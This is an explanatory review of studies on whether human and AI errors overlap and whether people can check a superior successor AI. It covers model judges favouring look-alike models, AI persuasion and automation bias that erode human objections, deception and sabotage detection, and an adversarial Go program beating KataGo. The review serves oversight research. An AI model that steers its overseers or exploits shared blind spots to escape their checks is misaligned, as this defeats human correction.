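AI makes it easy to produce many versions of a program, and in 2026 two groups of researchers tested whether those versions fail independently. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) used AI coding agents, which are language models with tools for writing and running programs, to repeat Knight and Leveson's experiment. They kept the original specification and used 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 entry tests, and 27 of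 those made no mistakes on a million inputs.

The other 21 overlapped heavily. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, while about 115 would be expected if they failed independently. Most of these failures came from one geometry problem. The specification asks whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points. For a long, flat triangle, that circle can be much bigger than the smallest one that contains the points. Agents from several companies made this mistake, in all three programming languages.

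Voting still helped: the average program failed on 387 inputs, and the average trio on 131. Of the trios, 68% never failed, against 56% of single programs. The worst trio failed on 419 inputs. In each of the three languages, two or more programs also failed together on 419 inputs, so voting seems to have removed the mistakes that only one program made and left the shared one in place.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested twelve models on a wider range of tasks, using 224 problems from programming contests. Majority votes among five programs raised the average chance of a fully correct solution from 88% to 91%. That is 44% of the improvement that independent errors would have brought, and the share fell to 24% when all five programs came from the same model. Telling a model to be unconventional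 made almost no difference. Errors overlapped more on extreme inputs, such as the largest values a problem allows, which is a problem for anyone who wants a second opinion mainly for unusual cases.

But Nogueira and colleagues also found that the stronger models' failures were more distinctive than the weaker ones'. Some of this may come from how they measured overlap. If one model fails one test out of ten and another fails five, including that one, their failures overlap as much as they can, yet the pair gets only a third of the score that two identical records would. A model that rarely fails will therefore tend to look different from a weak one.

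### Measuring whether two judges share mistakes

Two very accurate judges will agree most of the time simply because both are usually right, so raw agreement says little about shared mistakes. Error consistency, which Robert Geirhos and colleagues introduced in 2020 to compare image classifiers with people, corrects for this. It starts with the proportion of questions on which the two judges are either both right or both wrong. It then subtracts the proportion expected by chance, and divides by the most that the difference could have been:

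error consistency = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

If two judges are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they will both be right on 81% of questions and both be wrong on 1%, so their results are expected to match on 82%. If their results actually match on 91%, which is halfway between 82% and 100%, their error consistency is 0.5. A score of zero means that they overlap no more than independent judges would, and a negative score means that they tend to fail on different questions.

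Error consistency ignores which wrong answer each judge gives and how confident it is. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) devised a measure that takes both into account, called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Suppose one model gives answer A a probability of 80% and answer B 20%, while another gives them 60% and 40%. If each model picked an answer at random using its own probabilities, their answers would match 56% of the time (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4). CAPA averages this figure over all questions and corrects it for chance with the same formula as error consistency.

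CAPA's correction assumes that independent models would spread their wrong answers evenly over the wrong options. Real multiple-choice questions often have one wrong option that is much more tempting than the others, so two models could get a high CAPA score because each independently chose that option. CAPA therefore shows that models make the same mistakes, but not whether the cause lies in the models or the questions.

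### Better models, more similar mistakes

Using CAPA, Goel and colleagues found that the mistakes of leading language models have become more alike as the models have improved. Kim, Garg and colleagues found the same trend by a simpler method in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). They counted how often two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong had chosen the same wrong answer. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another, it happened 42% of the time, compared with about 13% at random.

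Models from the same company agreed more on their mistakes, and so did more accurate models, but which mattered more depended on the leaderboard. On the 71-model leaderboard, sharing a company added about two percentage points to a pair's agreement, while an increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy added more than five. On the 349-model leaderboard, sharing a company added nearly seven points and sharing a basic design nearly eight, while the same increase in accuracy added little more than one. Accuracy raised agreement on both, so rival companies' excellent models may be worse checks on each other than their mediocre ones.

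Two effects can explain some of this without the models thinking alike in any deeper way. If the official answer to a question is wrong, two better models will more often both give the true answer, and Kim and colleagues will count that as a shared mistake. Good models also get the easy questions right, so the questions they miss are the ones most likely to mislead everyone. The second effect would still be a problem for a successor that wanted an independent opinion, because it would get the same wrong answer whatever the reason.

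Shared mistakes also distort how models judge each other. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, this overrated models less accurate than that one, because their wrong answers counted as right when they matched its mistakes. It also underrated more accurate models, whose right answers counted as wrong where the grading model had erred. Goel and colleagues found that models acting as judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy. One judge rated a small model from its own family 71% correct and a larger model from another company 67% correct, although the larger one scored ten percentage points higher on the multiple-choice version of the test.

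Another experiment by Goel and colleagues gives more reason to think that a stronger mind can benefit from a weaker one that differs from it. They trained stronger models on weaker models' answers, and the stronger models improved more on tasks where the two were less alike. But the experiment involved only AI models, and the benefit came from training, so it doesn't show that a person could catch a particular error.

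Models' errors overlap similarly in forecasts of real events. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked models from three companies (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) for the probability of yes on 568 yes-or-no questions whose answers were already known. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. By Kish's formula, that makes the three models worth about 1.2 independent forecasters.

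The figure probably overstates how far the models shared mistaken beliefs. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, where yes counts as 1 and no as 0. Two forecasters who said 50% to every question would have identical errors, and so a correlation of 1, even though both had only admitted that they didn't know. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters, but the comparison is fair only if those figures were calculated in the same way.

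### People and AI on the same questions

The value of a human check depends most on how people's errors relate to an AI's. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) measured this directly. They collected 200 real photographs of the kind people submit in everyday disputes, such as pictures of dented cars and spoiled food, and had six image generators produce a fake version of each. Then 136 members of the public and four AI models tried to tell real from fake.

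The correlation between two models' correct answers ranged from 0.66 to 0.84, compared with only 0.26 to 0.34 between people and any one model. All four models missed the same 39% of the fakes, about four times the proportion expected if their errors had been independent. A court seeking a second opinion on one model's verdict would have got a more independent one from a member of the public than from another model.

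One fake image showed burnt toast on a plate with freshly diced tomatoes. All four models called it real with high confidence, and one cited the natural textures and lighting. A human participant rejected it because nobody would serve burnt food with perfectly good tomatoes. The models presumably had the relevant knowledge, since people write a lot about food, but they didn't apply it. People made other mistakes. They rejected just over half of the real receipts as fakes, often because of creases and other ordinary flaws, while the best model correctly classified 90% of the receipts, real and fake.

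The human majority was right and the model majority wrong on 18.8% of images, and the reverse on 10.4%. So when the two disagreed, people were right nearly two-thirds of the time. That is far better than the blunt alarm's 2.3%, but it depends on the conditions of the test. The people were about as accurate as the best model, whereas a successor's human advisers would be less accurate than the successor. Six out of seven images were also fakes, and the models' main weakness was classifying fakes as real. They never misjudged a real photograph, while people wrongly rejected 36% of them. In a collection of mostly real photographs, most human objections would have been false alarms.

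The gap between 0.3 and 0.7 may also be smaller than it looks. Tan and colleagues had only two or three human judgments for a typical image, too few to measure reliably how hard people find it. Noise in a measure pulls its correlations towards zero, so the true correlation between people and models is probably higher than 0.34.

Still, a study of a very different task produced nearly the same figures. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) compared people and AI models on puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after some transformation, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The correlation between people's success rates on the puzzles and a model's was 0.30 to 0.34. The correlation between one model setup and another was 0.49 to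 0.82, though three of the four setups were the same model with different amounts of reasoning, which must explain some of their agreement.

Two of the four setups were more accurate than the average person, so low model accuracy alone doesn't explain the weak correlation. But the most capable models now solve nearly all of these puzzles, which leaves people few errors to correct, however independent their own errors may be.

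A correlation of 0.3 may also be too high for some purposes. In a weighted average of numerical estimates, a correlation of 0.05 made a person's estimate useless when their typical error was 20 times the AI's. With a correlation of 0.3, the estimate deserves positive weight only if the person's typical error is less than about 3.3 times the AI's. Correlations between right and wrong answers don't translate directly into correlations between numerical errors, but the comparison suggests that people would help a successor more by raising alarms than by contributing estimates to an average.

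### Mistakes that AI inherits from people

The main reason to expect people and AI to err together is that today's AI learned from human writing, mistakes included.

Spiro found signs of this in the forecasts. The models tended to overestimate the chance that events would happen, more so for some subjects than for others. Spiro compared this pattern with the average errors of human forecasters on questions that closed before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, when few people could have been copying an AI. The two patterns had a correlation of 0.87. On technology questions, people and models both overestimated the chance of yes by an average of 25 percentage points.

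The match is striking, but it rests on only five subject areas, and the technology figure comes from just 16 questions. For questions that closed after ChatGPT's release, the correlation was −0.28. Spiro suggests that forecasters may have learned to correct for the bias, but with so few questions, chance could explain the change. The result is weak evidence that AI inherits human biases.

LeGris and colleagues offer better evidence, based on more than 10,000 distinct wrong answers from people and models. For each wrong answer, they had an AI look for a small change to the correct rule that would produce that answer, and it found one for about half of them. The changed rule gives some idea of what the solver may have been thinking.

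People and models made much the same kinds of mistakes. Both tended to settle on rules that were too simple, or that fitted only some of the examples. In one puzzle, the solver has to colour the least common shape red and the rest blue. Many people coloured the rightmost shape red instead, which fits the first two examples but not the third. The most common type of mistake for both people and models was this one, in which the solver does the right thing based on the wrong feature.

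The better models made mistakes more like people's. LeGris and colleagues trained a program to identify whether a person or a model had made a given mistake, and scored it on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.68 to 0.77 for the two setups that were less accurate than people. It scored 0.57 to 0.63 for the two that were more accurate, which was not reliably better than guessing.

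People and models therefore made the same kinds of mistake but tended to make them on different puzzles. The difference in puzzles matters more for a check, because an auditor who makes the same kinds of mistake as the finance department can still catch the department's errors if the two make them on different entries. The shared habits are still a warning, because a successor and its human advisers might both accept a simple theory that fits most of the evidence, and then the advisers would not object.

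The repeat of Knight and Leveson's experiment provides similar evidence. Human programmers in 1986 and AI programmers in 2026 both made mistakes with geometry. The AI may have picked up bad habits from human code, or the geometry may just be hard, which would fit Eckhardt and Lee's model. We can't tell which from the data, because every AI programmer has learned from human examples.

### Would an AI trained less on human data drift away from people?

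Future AI models might learn less from human writing than today's models do, and more from experiments, simulations and their own reasoning. Whether that would make their mistakes less like people's depends on what causes the mistakes.

Mistakes copied from human writing should become rarer in successor AIs. People are least able to catch these mistakes, so losing them would leave a successor with fewer errors in total, and people might notice a larger share of the rest. Faults in how an AI was built or trained would remain, and could multiply if its training became stranger. For example, a flipped sign could reverse a successor's goals, and people have no particular reason to share that fault.

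Misleading evidence could lead people and their AI successors to the same false theory even if they shared nothing but the world they live in, just as it can fool voters who never speak to each other.

Better models may make more similar mistakes because, as they improve, they converge on a single picture of the world, including errors where the evidence is misleading. Kim and colleagues mention some evidence that models converge in more than their answers, such as work showing that researchers can translate one model's internal representations of text into another's. If good minds converge whatever they learn from, an AI that had never read human writing might end up more like people than its origins would suggest.

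But a much simpler explanation for the convergence in these studies is that companies train the models on much the same text. Two minds that are right more often also share more true beliefs, but that doesn't determine whether their remaining errors overlap. In Littlewood and Miller's terms, both could have very few hard cases, and those cases could still differ.

Researchers could partly test why the same questions are hard for models and people by training a series of equally capable models on steadily smaller shares of human data. They could then measure how closely the questions that are hard for each model match those that are hard for people. If the match weakened as the human share fell, the models probably inherited the overlap from human data. If it held steady, the cause would more likely be the questions themselves, and a successor could not make its errors more independent of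 people's just by learning from other sources.

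## Would people keep thinking independently alongside superior AI?

The people who judged photographs and solved grid puzzles in those comparisons worked apart from the AI models. People living alongside a successor would probably learn from it, use its tools and hear its opinions, and they might start to make its mistakes even though their minds remained very different from its own. They could lose their independence this way while thinking as carefully as before, because independence depends on how their judgments relate to the successor's.

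A person can become more accurate in a way that makes them useless as a check on an AI. Someone who is right 70% of the time and starts copying an AI that is right 99% of the time will also be right 99% of the time, but they will make the same mistakes as the AI and so can't catch any of them.

Partial copying is harder to notice because the remaining objections are as reliable as before. Suppose the sharp alarm, the person who catches 90 of the AI's 100 errors, adopts the AI's opinion on a random half of all questions. They now catch only 45 errors and raise half as many objections, so the AI's saving from the alarm falls from 8,055 units to about 4,030. A successor that checked only the objections it received would find nothing wrong with them.

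### How agreement stops carrying information

In an information cascade, people judge in turn, and each sees the earlier answers but not the reasons for them. At some point it makes sense for everyone to ignore their own impression and copy. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch showed in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992) that this can happen very early, even if everyone is rational and nobody cares about fitting in.

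*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example. Suppose everyone's own impression is right 70% of the time. Ann says yes, and so does Bob, whose impression is also yes. Carol's impression is no, but Ann and Bob outnumber her two to one, so she says yes too. Dan knows that Carol would have said yes whatever her impression was, so he learns nothing from her answer and is in the same position as she was. The same is true of everyone after him, so even if a million people say yes, their answers reflect only Ann's and Bob's impressions.

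If Ann and Bob disagree, their answers cancel out and the next two people start over, so the cascade begins with the first pair who agree. Both members of a pair are right 49% of the time and both are wrong 9% of the time, so the crowd settles on the wrong answer in 9 out of 58 cascades, or about 16%. A majority of 101 people who answered independently would almost never be wrong.

If a successor AI answers first, the cascade starts immediately, because the 99% accurate AI's answer counts for as much as the answers of 5.4 people and the first person copies it whatever their own impression is. If the AI is wrong and a thousand people answer after it, all of them will agree with it, whereas about 700 would have disagreed if they had answered before it.

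Ordinary information cascades rest on so few opinions that a little public news can end them. A cascade of deference to a superior AI would be harder to end, because someone would have to publish five independent contrary judgments before the next person had reason to trust their own.

People copy AI less than this theory predicts. *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which groups of 11 people took turns judging whether news stories were true. The AI was right 75% of the time, and people's own impressions were right only about 51.5% of the time, so they should all have copied it. Instead, when they saw the AI's prediction after forming an impression, they gave it about half as much weight as their own impression.

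Most people did not give the AI more weight than themselves. That was a mistake if they wanted to be right, but it kept some of their own information in the record. This protection was limited, because when the AI was wrong, groups that saw its prediction still did much worse than groups that had no AI.

### Persuasion by conversation

An AI can also change the impression itself. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in almost 19,000 typed conversations, most of them about UK policies. The humans included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. On a 100-point scale of agreement, the debaters moved people 8.3 points further than a chat about a neutral topic did, and the AI moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

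The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. People were also bad at noticing false claims. A persuader's share of inaccurate claims barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

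Five to ten months after a 14-minute conversation with the AI, its influence had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, which suggests that people largely recover from a single conversation. Nobody has tested whether they would recover from talking to a persuasive AI every day.

A successor AI looking for a second opinion from humans would not want to persuade them, but it might do so just by explaining itself. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models, which were instructed to persuade, on 76,977 people and found that supplying facts and evidence was the most persuasive of eight strategies. This strategy made some models less accurate (in one version of GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%), but the falsehoods don't seem to be what persuaded people, since telling a model to make things up did not make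 it more convincing. Even an honest successor that explained its plans in detail could therefore talk people out of objections it needed to hear.

### Shared tools and similar writing

People who use the same AI tools may grow more alike without anyone trying to persuade them. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) cites earlier studies which found that people who write with language models converge in style, even if their models come from different companies. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) argues that this convergence reinforces itself, because models favour common phrases and ideas, which their users then absorb.

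Similar writing is weak evidence of similar mistakes, since two auditors can write in the same house style and still find different faults in the accounts. An experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) is more worrying, because when people wrote with a chatbot's help, their own opinions moved towards the model's, as did the text. Writing tools probably also affect people differently. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* mentions that students who already enjoyed writing tended to add their own thinking to the AI's text, while those who struggled were more likely to adopt it wholesale.

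### Accepting a machine's wrong answer

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two errors that result from it, following bad advice and missing problems that the machine did not flag. The second matters more when people serve as a check on a superior AI, because their job is to find problems the AI has not flagged. Most of the recent experiments, however, measure the first.

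Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle. They deliberately used an AI model that got nearly all of the questions wrong. In their first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the time without the AI and only 6% when they could consult it.

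Across the experiments, when no money was at stake, people with access to the AI were right 9.2% of the time, compared with 27.5% for people without it. So the AI displaced correct answers that some people would have given on their own. In the experiment that measured confidence, access to the AI raised confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100.

In the last experiment, the AI's advice appeared without anyone asking for it. Paying people ten cents for a right answer and charging them ten cents for a wrong one raised accuracy only from 7% to 14%, while people who never saw the advice were right 27% of the time.

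Film trivia is an easy thing to be careless about, and specialists doing their own work seem to resist better. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not, and all four of the latter tested experts on realistic tasks. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples before and after seeing an AI's estimate. The AI led them to overturn a correct judgment in only 38 of 560 assessments, or 7%, and to correct a wrong one in 29. (The AI can't have contradicted a correct judgment in all 560 cases, so the experts gave way more often than 7% of the time when it did.)

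Some people trust AI advice too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared a sample from the US military academy at West Point with one from the general public. People switched to wrong AI advice in 9.0% of cases in one sample and 3.9% in the other, and both groups were more likely to reject correct advice than to accept wrong advice. This reluctance to change their minds would keep a human check independent, but it would also cause more false alarms.

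### Have AI errors spread to human forecasters?

Spiro's forecasting study, which found that different models make much the same errors, also tested whether people had picked up those errors from AI. Spiro examined 179 questions on the forecasting site Metaculus that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved slightly towards the models' between the start of that month and the following February. But they were also moving towards the truth, and after allowing for that, Spiro found no clear sign of AI influence.

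This is only mildly reassuring. The study had about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. It also looked for influence only a few months after ChatGPT came out, using forecasts from models that did not exist at the time. And Metaculus publishes a median, which would hardly change if a few people copied an AI.

The bigger problem is that these forecasters had much less reason to copy the AI than people would have to copy a superior successor. They were much more accurate, with an average squared error of 0.084, compared with 0.161 for the best model.

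### What a successor would have to do

A successor that wanted a real check would have to ask people for their opinions before giving its own. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch suggested in 1992 that a group may do better if early answers stay hidden for a while, and that ideally the least accurate members should answer first. They could not see how this order would arise on its own, but a successor could impose it.

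The experiments support this. Lu and colleagues found that people gave an AI prediction about as much weight as six other people's judgments if they saw it before forming an impression, and about as much as three and a half if they saw it afterwards. *Trusting the Tool* also reports that making people decide first reduces over-reliance.

When a successor AI asks people to review a plan, they can guess that it favors the plan. It could make its preference harder to guess by also asking them to review plans it has rejected. It should also record people's answers before giving its reasons, because those who change their minds after hearing the reasons are no longer giving an independent opinion.

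Asking people first does little good if everything they know comes from the successor, because any mistake in its measurements will mislead them too. They need their own instruments and records, and teachers who learned from something other than the successor. Lu and colleagues suggest showing different people different AI predictions, which kept crowds better informed in their simulations. But this works best when the predictions have independent errors, which a successor could not get by copying itself.

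The successor would also have to avoid steering people, which takes more than not lying. It could get almost any verdict it wanted by choosing which true facts to show them, or by consulting only the people who usually agree with it.

Finally, objecting has to be safe. If half the people who spot an error are too afraid to report it, the successor loses half the warnings and can no longer treat silence as agreement. Even a little inconvenience can suppress corrections. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort.

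Rewarding every objection would also be a mistake, because it would produce false alarms. The payments in the film experiments are a better model, since they rewarded right answers, penalized wrong ones and did neither for "I don't know". Such payments work only when somebody eventually learns the right answer from another source.

### Could it avoid influencing people?

A critic might say that people cannot serve as an independent check because they could not live near a superior mind without deferring to it. *AI-Powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* (2026) predicts that many people will blindly defer to AI assistants that seem much smarter than them. Even if a successor said nothing, people who knew it was nearly always right might try to guess its opinion and adopt it.

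A successor that wanted people to check its views would have a reason not to influence them, since doing so would defeat its purpose. But it may also have reasons to influence them, such as getting their cooperation, and it might fail to avoid influencing them even if it tried. The errors it most needs people to catch are its own false beliefs. When it passes one on, it will think it is teaching people something, and it will take the end of their objections as a sign that they have learned.

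A superior AI could still measure its influence on people without knowing who was right. It could randomly choose some people to have little contact with it, as Hackenburg and colleagues gave some people a neutral conversation, and compare their answers with everyone else's. If the two groups' answers diverged over time, that would show that contact was changing people's judgment, but not whether the change was for better or worse.

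People who had little contact with the successor would be a more independent check on it, but they would know less about what it was doing. If its plans depended on science that only it could teach, they might be unable to judge those plans at all.

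## Can people catch the mistakes of AI that outperforms them?

Even if people stay independent and keep making different mistakes from the AI, someone still has to work out which of them is wrong on each question. Researchers have run more than a hundred experiments looking for complementarity, where a human and an AI together do better than either does alone.

### Teams that do worse than their better member

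*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, human-AI teams did 0.64 standard deviations better than people working alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better.

When people were more accurate than the AI, the team did better than either alone, by 0.46, but when the AI was more accurate, the team did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. One experiment in the collection shows both outcomes with an AI that was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. People classifying pictures of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was still below the AI's 73%.

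If the person's errors and the AI's were independent, at least one of them was right on about 88% of the hotel reviews. But the people chose badly between their own answer and the AI's. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse at a task are also worse at judging when to trust themselves.

In more than 95% of the teams, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer, whereas a successor would presumably make the final decision itself. The loss of 0.54 is therefore a good reason not to defer to people, but it doesn't show that their opinions are worthless, since a decision-maker who weighs an opinion correctly can always ignore it. Only three experiments gave people and the AI separate parts of the task in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 could easily have been chance.

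Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) point out in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that most of the AI systems in these experiments were also simple classifiers. But they describe much the same result with a language model. Doctors who could use GPT-4 had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76%, compared with 74% for doctors without it and 92% for GPT-4 alone.

Medicine also provides a counterexample. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that, across more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases, mixed groups of people and AI models were more accurate than groups of either kind. Adding an AI to a group of people helped, and so did adding people to a group of AIs, because people and AIs made different errors. Pooling opinions in this way doesn't depend on one doctor knowing when to overrule an AI.

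### Knowing when to ask

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) used a fixed rule, rather than a person, to choose between AI and human answers. They collected 1,886 questions from nine sources, covering expert knowledge, factual accuracy, long documents and deception detection. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered each question 20 times. More than 420 members of the public also took part, with three to five of them answering each question. The rule picked either the AI's answer or the human majority's, depending on how confident each had been.

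On the 952 questions that Xu and colleagues kept for the test, the AI alone was right 68.9% of the time and the human majority 49.9%. The best rule was right 69.3% of the time, a gain of 0.4 percentage points over the AI alone, or about four questions. The study was far too small to rule out luck.

A perfect rule for choosing between the human and AI answers would have done much better, raising accuracy to about 78%, because people were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of questions. That share would have been about 15.5% if human and AI errors had been independent. Instead, people correctly answered only about 29% of the questions the AI got wrong, compared with about 60% of those it got right. Some of that overlap comes from mixing easy and hard sources, since nearly everyone failed one set of very difficult academic questions.

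The rule missed most of the 8.9% because the AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. On the deception questions, its confidence gave no indication of whether its answer was right. The rules used the AI's answer on at least 93% of questions, including most of the ones where people could have helped.

Xu and colleagues then tried two ways of helping people with the questions where the AI was least confident. One was to show people the AI's two most likely answers, which raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%. But about two-thirds of the improvement came from the minority of questions that the AI had answered correctly. On the questions the AI got wrong, the gain was small enough to be due to chance, as we would expect from automation bias.

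In the other method, the AI split each question into about nine smaller ones and asked people only about those it was unsure of. This did not help at all on the deception questions. For a conversation in which an AI gave gardening advice and might have been acting deceptively, the model wrote questions about gardening but none about whether the AI's behaviour was suspicious. A successor that decides what to ask people could fail in the same way, because it has no reason to ask about an error it doesn't suspect.

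One encouraging result was that people and the AI tended to notice different kinds of deception. People were better at recognising manipulation and the signs of everyday fraud, while the AI was better at finding technical threats and sabotage hidden in routine work. On one of the three deception sets, people were slightly more accurate than the AI, at 83.3% to 81.7%. Experts might have done better, but a stronger model would have made fewer errors for them to find.

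Human judgment also failed to improve an AI's forecasts in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026). Language models, 346 managers and three investors with business degrees predicted which of 30 technology ventures would raise the most money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, before anyone knew the results. The best model's ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the real one, and the best investor's had 0.45. Combining the two gave 0.67, worse than the model alone. Combining two strong models gave 0.77, though that improvement could be chance.

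Csaszar and colleagues used simple averages and votes, which give a weak forecaster far too much influence, so the investor may still have known something that the model didn't. The managers' results suggest this. Their combined ranking was poor, with a correlation of 0.19, but their five favourite ventures raised 85% as much as the actual top five, compared with only 50% for the best investor's five. Several models' top fives also passed 83%, so the managers didn't beat the AI, but they were much better at spotting big successes than their overall ranking suggests.

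Byun and Wilder also found that people's and models' errors were positively correlated on forecasting questions and predictions of social-science results. Telling the model to focus on factors others might have missed weakened the correlations but did not reliably remove them.

### The condition for a better team

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, worked out exactly what a team needs in order to beat both its members. Take yes-or-no questions, and assume that the team never departs from an answer its members agree on. The team's answer can then differ from the AI's only when the person disagrees and the team takes the person's side. If the person is right, the team gets a question right that the AI got wrong, and if the person is wrong, the reverse happens. So:

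team's accuracy − AI's accuracy = share of questions where it rightly overrules the AI − share where it wrongly overrules the AI

The team therefore beats the AI only if it is right more than half the time when it overrules the AI. Likewise, it beats the person only if it is right more than half the time when it sides with the AI against the person. Complementarity requires both, but if the AI is more accurate than the person, the first condition is enough, because a team that beats the AI also beats the person.

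More than half is a hard standard to meet when the AI is rarely wrong, and even the sharp alarm, at 48%, would narrowly miss it. But that standard is for deferring to people, and a successor can benefit from investigating their objections even when they fall well short of it.

Campagner and colleagues applied their analysis to seven sets of medical decisions. In each, clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's advice and then made a final decision. The researchers simulated the AI in five of the seven sets. The last column is calculated from their counts of who was right at each stage, and covers the cases in which clinicians kept their own answer when the AI disagreed.

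| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Clinicians with AI | Overrulings that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 46% |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% |
| Risk of gut bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 39% |
| Small-bowel lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 49% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 83% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 59% |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 79% |

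The team beat both members in the last three tasks, the same three where clinicians were more accurate than the AI to begin with. Campagner and colleagues call the pattern in the other four a "dominance trap". In their account, a much stronger AI discourages people from correcting it, so the team loses the corrections it would need to beat the AI.

Their own counts suggest a simpler explanation. In the four failures, clinicians kept their answer at least 84% of the time when they had been right and the AI wrong. But they also kept between 59% and 84% of their wrong answers when the AI had been right, and the AI was right in most of the disagreements. The clinicians judging ulcerative colitis kept their wrong answers about as often (66%), but their team still came out ahead because they were more accurate than the AI in the first place. So a team can start to fail when the AI gets better,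 even if the people in it behave exactly as they did before.

A successor could try to learn from past disagreements which human objections to accept. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, observe that complementarity, where a human-AI team outperforms either alone, can be seen only once the right answers are known, so people can't use it to decide whom to believe at the time. They think a good record is still evidence that the team's method is reliable, but nobody knows how well such a record applies after the AI has been updated. That would be a particular problem for a successor that kept improving itself, since its record with people would mostly describe earlier versions.

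### Checking can be easier than finding

In nearly all of these experiments, people had to answer the same questions as the AI. Checking an answer can be far easier than finding it. In 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2⁶⁷ − 1 equals 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287. He reportedly spent his Sundays for three years finding those two numbers, but anyone who can do long multiplication can confirm the result within an hour.

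Mathematical proofs give weaker readers a similar advantage. A reader can reject a proof by finding one step that doesn't follow, without knowing how to fix that step or being able to come up with the rest of the proof.

Computer scientists have taken this idea much further with interactive proofs, in which a checker with limited computing power questions a prover with unlimited power. In a standard example, a colour-blind person has two balls that look the same to them, and a friend says that one is red and the other green. The colour-blind person hides the balls, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks the friend whether they were swapped. A friend who can see the difference will always answer correctly, while one who is bluffing can only guess. The chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million, so after 20 correct answers the colour-blind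 person can be almost certain that the balls differ, even though they can't see the difference.

In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that a checker of this kind can verify the answer to any problem that a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving it would take longer than the age of the universe. The result holds however much cleverer the prover is than the checker, and even if the prover is dishonest. This advantage of a weaker judge holds up better than any other when the gap in ability is very large.

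Interactive proofs do less to show that people are valuable as checkers, however, because the checker only tosses coins and follows rules, which software can do more reliably. The method also works only on precisely stated claims. A proof that a bridge can carry 40 tons is no help if the lorries weigh 60, and most of the plans a successor would want to review are harder to state precisely than the strength of a bridge.

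In debate, two AI models argue opposite sides and a weaker judge picks the winner. Margondai and colleagues cite an experiment in which debate raised judges' accuracy from 60% to 88% when the debaters had information that the judges lacked. In other settings, the gains shrank or disappeared.

### A blind spot in Go

Programs have played the board game Go better than any human since 2016. A few years later, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though human amateurs could beat it.

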